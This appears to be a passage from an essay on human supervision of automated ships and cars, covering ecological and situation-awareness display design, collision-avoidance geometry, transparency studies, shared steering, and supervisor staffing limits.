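Reading down the table shows how something is done, and reading up shows why. The ship avoids other ships by changing its relative motion, which it does by steering, which requires a rudder. If the ship won't turn, the crew can trace the links from steering to the equipment that does it, and so consider whether the autopilot is still on.

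The designer then looks for a way to draw the important relations, especially those that people have to work out themselves from ordinary instruments. For collision avoidance, these are the two kinds of motion in the second row.

### One encounter, two displays

Suppose your ship is heading north at 10 metres per second (about 19 knots). Another ship, 4,000 metres to the east and 4,000 metres to the north, is heading west at the same speed. If neither changes course or speed, they will collide in 400 seconds.

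A forecast display shows that the closest approach will be zero, in 6 minutes 40 seconds. It can sound an alarm whenever the predicted distance falls below a set limit. It gives the officer a large part of Level 3 SA without any mental arithmetic, but it doesn't show how to avoid the collision.

An ecological display shows which speeds and courses would keep the ships apart. To draw it, the designer subtracts the other ship's velocity from yours. The result is your motion relative to the other ship, which here points north-east, straight at it. If *D* is the present distance between the ships and *α* is the angle between this relative motion and the line joining them, the closest approach is

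*D* sin *α*.

*D* is 5,657 metres and *α* is zero, so the ships collide. To stay at least 1,000 metres away (an invented limit), you need an *α* of at least 10.2 degrees. The relative motions that would bring the ships closer than this form a wedge pointing at the other ship.

Few officers or pilots think in relative velocities, however. Van Paassen and colleagues describe their breakthrough with aircraft as the realisation that they could shift the wedge by the other craft's velocity. It then fits on the same diagram as the operator's own speed and heading. On a ship's version, an arrow shows your present speed and course, and you have to move its tip out of the wedge. (The idea is old. A naval instrument from 1892, the Battenberg course indicator, used the same geometry.)

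These are the distances for some of the choices on the diagram:

| Action | Closest approach if you act now | Closest approach if you act after 200 seconds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 0 m | 0 m |
| Slow to 8 m/s | 620 m | 310 m |
| Slow to 5 m/s | 1,790 m | 890 m |
| Turn 15° to the right | 740 m | 370 m |
| Turn 30° to the right | 1,460 m | 730 m |

If the officer waits 200 seconds, *D* halves, and so does every distance in the table. None of these actions would then keep the ships 1,000 metres apart, and the smallest right turn that would do so grows from about 20 degrees to 41. The officer can watch the wedge widen during the wait.

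The figures assume that a ship can turn or slow down instantly, which no ship can. Van Paassen and colleagues made the same simplification in early versions of their aircraft display. Because turning takes time, pilots who chose a heading just outside the wedge could still come too close to another aircraft. The designers adjusted the wedge to allow for the turning time.

Officers seldom slow down to avoid a collision, although the effect of doing so is simple to calculate. *Resilience in Maritime Transport for the Next Decade* (2023) examined 113 encounters in the southern North Sea in which one of two ships took action. Nearly all of those ships only turned to starboard (right), by 5 to 60 degrees. By contrast, participants in the simulated task in *Nautical Collision Avoidance* preferred to change speed, and sometimes broke the rules by crossing ahead of the other ship. A designer who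 tested a display only on people like these might optimise it for a manoeuvre that professionals rarely use.

With the forecast display, the officer still has to find a manoeuvre. That is easy with one ship, but with three, a turn away from one may lead towards another. The ecological display shows all the wedges together, so the officer has to choose among the clear options, some of which are bad. For example, a left turn of 21 degrees also clears the other ship by 1,000 metres, but it crosses that ship's bow, which a ship giving way should avoid under the collision rules.

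With either display, the officer also has to judge whether the other ship will hold its course and whether the data are right. Radar can check the positions that ships broadcast, but Procee and colleagues note that radar takes about three minutes to produce a reliable track and has to start again whenever either ship turns. Three minutes is nearly half the time available in this encounter. A wedge doesn't help an officer who isn't looking at the display, so the ecological display needs an alarm as well.

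### One screen for both views

Procee and colleagues designed their display by ecological methods but explain it in terms of Endsley's three levels. A marker over the real view of each ship supports Level 1 SA, a symbol showing which way the ship's bearing is changing supports Level 2, and a diagram of unsafe speeds and courses supports Level 3. The designers warn that officers could mistake seeing the marker for seeing the ship. *Improving operator situation awareness*, by Flach's co-authors at Delft, also presents ecological design as a way to improve SA.

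So the two views often lead to the same recommendations. On both, a display should show how close a vehicle is to a limit, what the automation is doing, and what it can't do. A display that only issues commands, such as "turn right 21 degrees", is inadequate on either view. A pilot who obeys such a command learns nothing about why it is right or what to do if it is wrong. Van Paassen and colleagues report that pilots using ecological displays usually used them to understand the conflict before acting, and said they preferred this extra insight to commands. That is encouraging, though people's preferences are weak evidence of how well they will perform.

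### A test with nuclear operators

Better evidence comes from an experiment in a full-scale nuclear plant simulator. Catherine Burns and colleagues published the SA results in 2008, and *Providing Operator Support during Monitoring for Unanticipated Events through Ecological Interface Design* (Lau, Jamieson and colleagues, 2008) reported how well the operators did their work. Six licensed crews used three kinds of display: computer versions of the plant's old wall panels, an improved version with some extra graphics, and ecological displays. The ecological displays covered only the turbine side of the plant, so the results concern one operator in each crew.

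Each crew worked through six scenarios. Plant procedures covered the faults in only three of them. In every scenario, the crew monitored for five to ten minutes before the first alarm, then dealt with the fault for 30 to 40 minutes.

The ecological displays improved SA mainly in the monitoring period of scenarios that no procedure covered. An expert also scored performance by awarding points for actions that specialists had listed beforehand. After the researchers adjusted for workload, the ecological displays had a clear advantage in performance only in the monitoring period of the same scenarios. The effect was statistically significant (*p* = 0.02) and accounted for 12% of the variation in scores.

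Ecological design theory also predicted an advantage after the alarm, when operators had to solve an unfamiliar problem, but none appeared. The evidence for the benefit also comes from just six runs with the ecological displays, one by each crew. The SA and performance results support each other only partly, because they come from the same people in the same runs. Still, the benefit appeared where a supervisor most needs it, in noticing an unanticipated fault before an alarm sounds. An early report, *Supporting situation awareness through ecological interface design* (2007), sensibly suggests adding task-based displays for situations that procedures cover.

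### Showing the automation's reasoning

The supervisor of a ship's automatic collision-avoidance system has to decide whether to let it carry out its plan. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness* (2024), van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues tested whether seeing the system's reasoning helps. They gave 34 navigators 16 traffic situations of varying complexity and displays with four levels of transparency. The levels differed in how much they showed of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and inputs.

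The displays followed Endsley's view. According to van de Merwe's thesis, *Agent Transparency and Human Performance in Supervisory Control*, the researchers used a goal-directed task analysis with 11 navigators to identify what supervisors needed to know, then developed the displays in workshops with five.

More transparency improved SA without increasing mental workload. Complex traffic generally reduced SA, but transparency cancelled this effect for Level 2 SA. But navigators took longer to understand the system's decisions when the display included its reasoning. A few extra seconds would hardly matter in the 400-second encounter, but they would leave a driver no time to avoid the stopped truck.

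The navigators' task was to interpret what the system was doing, so we can't tell from the experiment how often they would have stopped a bad manoeuvre. That matters because understanding a system may also make people more willing to go along with it. In *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2024) found that extra information did not improve SA at every level, and noticed a tendency towards passive decisions. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) report that people followed an imperfect aid more, and performed better, on a simplified collision task when they were told in advance which features of the task the aid used to make its recommendations. Following the aid more helps only if it is usually better than the person.

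Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) tried a more selective explanation in *Why This Avoidance Manoeuvre?*. Their program compares the system's plan with an alternative, such as turning the other way, and names the one consideration that most favours the plan. Four experienced officers generally liked this, especially when several ships were nearby, though their ratings suggested that it added to their workload. In a simple encounter, one officer ignored the explanation because the drawn path was enough.

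In an encounter with two oncoming ships, three of the four participants rejected the system's plan and wanted instead to radio the other ships and agree on a manoeuvre that departed from the collision rules. The system's explanation could only compare options the program had evaluated, and these didn't include a radio call. The study can't establish how useful such explanations are, since it had only four participants, who watched videos they could pause. But this encounter illustrates why Flach wants designers to study the work before they design the display.

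Designers also need a better test than asking people whether they understood. *Foundation models on the bridge* (2025) uses Endsley's levels to assess a takeover display for remote ship operators, and its debriefing includes a question about whether they felt they had enough information to take control. Operators can feel well informed when they are not, so asking them where the nearest ship was heading would reveal more.

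### Keeping a hand on the wheel

Some of what drivers know comes from steering, and no screen fully replaces it. In haptic shared control, the driver and the computer turn the wheel together. A motor pushes the wheel towards the computer's planned path, and the driver can feel the push and follow or resist it.

The usual alternative is traded control, in which only one of them steers at a time. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (2026) compares the two, along with manual steering, in a driving simulator. In its version of traded control, the computer stops steering when the driver applies more than 0.2 newton metres of torque to the wheel, roughly the twist from a 100-gram weight hanging 20 centimetres from the centre. It starts to take over again once the driver's torque has stayed below that for a second. Unlike in many of the Autopilot crashes, an accidental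 nudge therefore doesn't leave the car with no one steering.

*Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises earlier experiments by Mulder and colleagues on shared steering. In one, drivers had 1.4 seconds to avoid an obstacle. They hit it in 21.2% of cases when steering alone and in 15.2% with shared steering. In another, drivers performed better and with less effort at the wheel when steering was shared, and the researchers concluded that sharing kept them in the loop.

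These experiments compared shared steering with manual driving, but car companies often choose between shared steering and letting the car steer while the driver watches. A fairer test would reveal a stopped truck to drivers after half an hour of each. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel didn't make them respond sooner on the Swedish test track, but those drivers weren't steering, because the car turned the wheel itself.

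Endsley and Flach would both favour shared steering, for somewhat different reasons. Endsley would expect people who still carry out part of the task to understand it better. Flach would see the wheel as a display as well as a control, because if it stiffens as the car nears the edge of the lane, the driver can feel the limit without looking for it. But drivers who share the steering get much less rest than automation could give them, and one person supervising six ships can't share the steering of them all at once.

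### Designing the job

A good display can't make up for duties that no one could perform. Since attention to rare events fades, an employer can rotate people between watching and more active work, but every rotation adds a handover. Zhang, Xu and Guedes Soares (2025) report in *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human–Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* that unsafe human actions with autonomous ships concentrate at handovers and in emergencies. The next person should therefore watch for a few minutes before taking over, and the schedule should account for the route as well as the time, so that nobody changes places just before a narrow channel.

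A supervisor's duties can also include checks that would expose a wrong belief. If the officers of the *Royal Majesty* had been required to record, with each hourly plot, the distance between the GPS position and the position from the ship's second navigation system, they would have found a gap of about half a mile after the first hour and a mile after the second. Endsley could recommend this check because it keeps people mentally involved, and Flach because it gives them access to information that plotting the GPS position alone didn't.

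Limits on the number of vehicles per person are harder to set. Suppose each driverless car requests help at random, on average once every four hours, and each answer takes two minutes. One person serving 43 cars is busy 36% of the time, so more than one request in three has to wait. If ten people share 430 cars, still 43 each, fewer than one request in a hundred waits. That advantage disappears if a power cut knocks out a city's traffic lights and hundreds of cars request help at once.

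A simple legal ratio of vehicles to supervisors would not account for these differences. It would also set the same limit for answering questions and for continuous monitoring, although sharing vehicles among supervisors helps much less with monitoring because somebody has to keep up with each one. Endsley's theory suggests basing the limit on how many situations a person can follow, while Flach's critique suggests basing it on how long each vehicle can safely wait. An operating company should work out both limits and use the lower one.

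### When nobody could act in time

On either view, the car has to handle some emergencies without a human backup. Even on the dry road, somebody reading email under conditional automation can't look up, understand the scene and start braking for the truck in the 1.1 seconds available. Endsley would say the driver has no time to build SA, and Flach would say the car will have crossed the action boundary by the time the driver starts braking.

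A cap on how hard the automation can brake, like the one on Uber's test car, makes sense only if a person can brake harder in time. If nobody can, engineers must let the automation use all the grip the road allows, and make it slow down in advance wherever that wouldn't be enough.

A car designed without a human fallback can still have a brake pedal. A passenger who happens to look up may prevent a crash, and engineers who removed the pedal would have to make up for the lost rescues. But they shouldn't count on such rescues when they calculate whether the car is safe. Likewise, a ship shouldn't rely on rescue from shore in a channel where it would run aground before anyone there could take control. It needs to be able to stop or hold its position by itself, or have a crew on the bridge before it enters.
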